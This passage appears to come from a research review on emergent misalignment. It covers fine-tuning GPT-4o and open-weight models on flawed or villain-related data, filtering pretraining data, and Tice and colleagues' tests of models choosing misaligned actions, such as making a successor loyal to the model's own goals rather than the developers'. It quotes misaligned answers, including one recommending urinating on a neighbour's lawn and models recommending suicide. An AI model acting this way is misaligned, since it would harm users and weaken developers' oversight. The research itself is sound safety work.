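| Pages that activate the feature | Not tested | 10.42% |

The experiment lacks a control that scores 50,000 random pages in the same way and keeps the best 1,000. If pairs based on these also produced a rate of about 10%, the judge's selection alone would explain the gain, and activation search would at most have reduced the number of pages to score. If the rate stayed near 4%, the feature would have contributed something that the judge's selection alone couldn't. Testing the feature's top pages without the judge's selection would show whether high activation is enough by itself.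 It may not be, because one feature's top pages include testimony against abuse.

### OpenAI's human-written datasets

Wang and colleagues had tested a different kind of human-written data, most of it flawed or ordinary work with no villains. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten datasets, most with 5,000 to 6,000 examples. Three had known flaws: functions from real software that had security holes, poor answers to maths questions, and general questions and answers that were broken or violated OpenAI's content rules. The other seven contained sound counterparts to these or ordinary maths and code.

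Some of the resulting models had moderate to high misalignment scores after only five to ten training steps. But misalignment rose with incoherence, and among models that met a limit on incoherence, every dataset produced less than 1% misalignment. The flawed datasets produced only slightly more misalignment than the sound ones, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature's activation barely changed.

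The misaligned answers were also milder than those of models trained on synthetic bad advice. For example, when a user wanted to keep a neighbour off the lawn, a model trained on harmless Python functions first suggested a polite request and a sign, and finally recommended urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance".

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make minimal edits to the answers in four of the datasets. Many of the edits are almost impossible to notice at a glance, but models trained on the edited answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. The team suspects that training a model on text it wouldn't have written disrupts it, particularly after reinforcement learning.

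The same effect could explain why human-written web pages made the open-weight models incoherent, whether or not the pages were about villains. In GPT-4o, model-generated phrasing kept the answers coherent but reduced misalignment. The synthetic pairs based on web pages may therefore have worked because their phrasing preserved coherence while their content caused the misalignment.

Human-written data had a clearer effect on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. This version scored 7% for misalignment before any fine-tuning, partly because it sometimes recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems. Training it on harmless human-written data as much as tripled the score while its answers stayed coherent, but mostly by making the same few kinds of bad answer more common.

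The flawed datasets in these experiments were mostly incompetent, not malicious, while the web pages retrieved by persona features were often malicious but weren't written as answers to questions. Neither study tested malicious advice that people wrote in reply to a question, as some forum users do. Wang and colleagues say that more clearly malicious human-written data might still cause true emergent misalignment.

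### Why fine-tuning can't settle what pretraining taught

Both studies fine-tuned models that already had the features. Such experiments can show whether a text strengthens a feature or connects it to the assistant's role, but not whether the feature would have formed without that text.

Even if training on the retrieved documents clearly produces the behaviour, the model may not have originally learned it from them. Training on the synthetic pairs made the Gemma models misaligned, but the models can't have learned their personas from these pairs, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them after the models' original training had ended. Failing to produce the behaviour doesn't rule the documents out either. A model may learn little more from a page that it learned a great deal from during pretraining, because it already predicts that page well.

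Text also plays a different role in pretraining, where the model learns to continue a villain's speech, than in fine-tuning, where it learns what to say as the assistant. Even if a model learned everything it knows about villains from fan pages, training it on more fan pages might not change the assistant's character.

A direct test would change the pretraining data:

1. Search the model's actual pretraining corpus for documents that activate a persona feature.
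2. Pretrain one new model without the highest-ranked documents and another with extra copies of them.
3. Pretrain a control model without the same number of random documents, matched for topic and length.
4. Give all the models the same chat training, then fine-tune them on the same bad advice.
5. Compare their misalignment rates, and check whether each has a corresponding persona feature.

If the model trained without the top-ranked documents became less misaligned than the control, those documents would have contributed to the behaviour. If it became just as misaligned, either those documents didn't matter or the remaining ones had the same effect. Removing progressively more documents from the top of the ranking would help distinguish these cases.

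The last step is difficult because separately pretrained models don't share directions, so the original feature's vector can't be reused in a new model. Researchers would have to either train a new autoencoder for each model and identify the corresponding feature by the documents that activate it most and the effect of steering with it, or use a crosscoder that covers several models.

The main obstacle to the direct test is compute. The test needs at least three pretraining runs, and each run in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 GPU hours for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, or a little over eight days on 100 GPUs. Those experiments and an earlier set on dangerous knowledge come closest to the direct test, but both research teams chose the documents by subject rather than by feature.

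### Filtering out knowledge and filtering out character

Removing documents from pretraining can change a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A model trained with this filter in pretraining and a looser one in the last stage scored 34% on four-choice questions that are hard to guess, compared with 44% for the unfiltered model and 25% for chance. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, and their general abilities didn't suffer.

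The results were different for toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and others (2025), one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the other, and it was substantially easier to manipulate with prompts containing examples of compliance with harmful requests.

They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small group of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which don't require any particular fact. A villainous persona looks more like a propensity. If they are right, deleting a feature's top documents would probably not remove the persona, because milder examples of the same character appear throughout the training data. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes largely from small models and from tests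 of whether models comply with harmful requests, not whether they adopt a persona.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues tested behaviour closer to character. They pretrained models on different amounts of text about AI systems, then gave them situations in which they had to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

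| Pretraining data | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining text about a kind of character can clearly change how a model behaves when it plays that character, even when the added documents make up only about 1% of the training data. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that chose at random or always picked the first option would score 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore mean that the model became less decisive, not more malicious. The filter removed favourable, neutral and unfavourable discussion of AI, so the drop to 31% doesn't show which kind was responsible.

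The differences shrank after chat training but didn't disappear. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. But the model given documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the unfiltered one. Similarly, Li and others found that toxic pretraining text can make a model easier to detoxify later. Removing every villain from a corpus might therefore make a model behave worse after chat training.

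Two negative results are especially relevant to personas. Tice and colleagues found that this kind of pretraining did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. They also tried adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, during the last tenth of pretraining. This worked much less well than documents that directly describe how an AI behaves in high-stakes situations. They note that stories spend much of their text on plot and scenery, and that the direct descriptions closely resemble the test questions.

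Neither result shows that fictional villains are harmless. The filter targeted discussion of AI and unfavourable portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, so stories about scheming courtiers or cruel husbands would usually have stayed in the data. Persona features activate on this kind of story, and the study did not measure the effect of removing such stories.

The project's models would be well suited to answering this question. Tice and colleagues have released them along with their data, so a researcher could search the real pretraining corpus instead of a proxy. Half of the direct test, adding documents about villainous AI, may also be practical, since documents about well-behaved AI had nearly as much effect when the team added them only at the very end of pretraining. After chat training, those models chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with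 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout. Adding documents about villainous AI at that stage would take a small fraction of the compute of a full run. Removing them would still require pretraining from the start, because by then the model has already learned from them.
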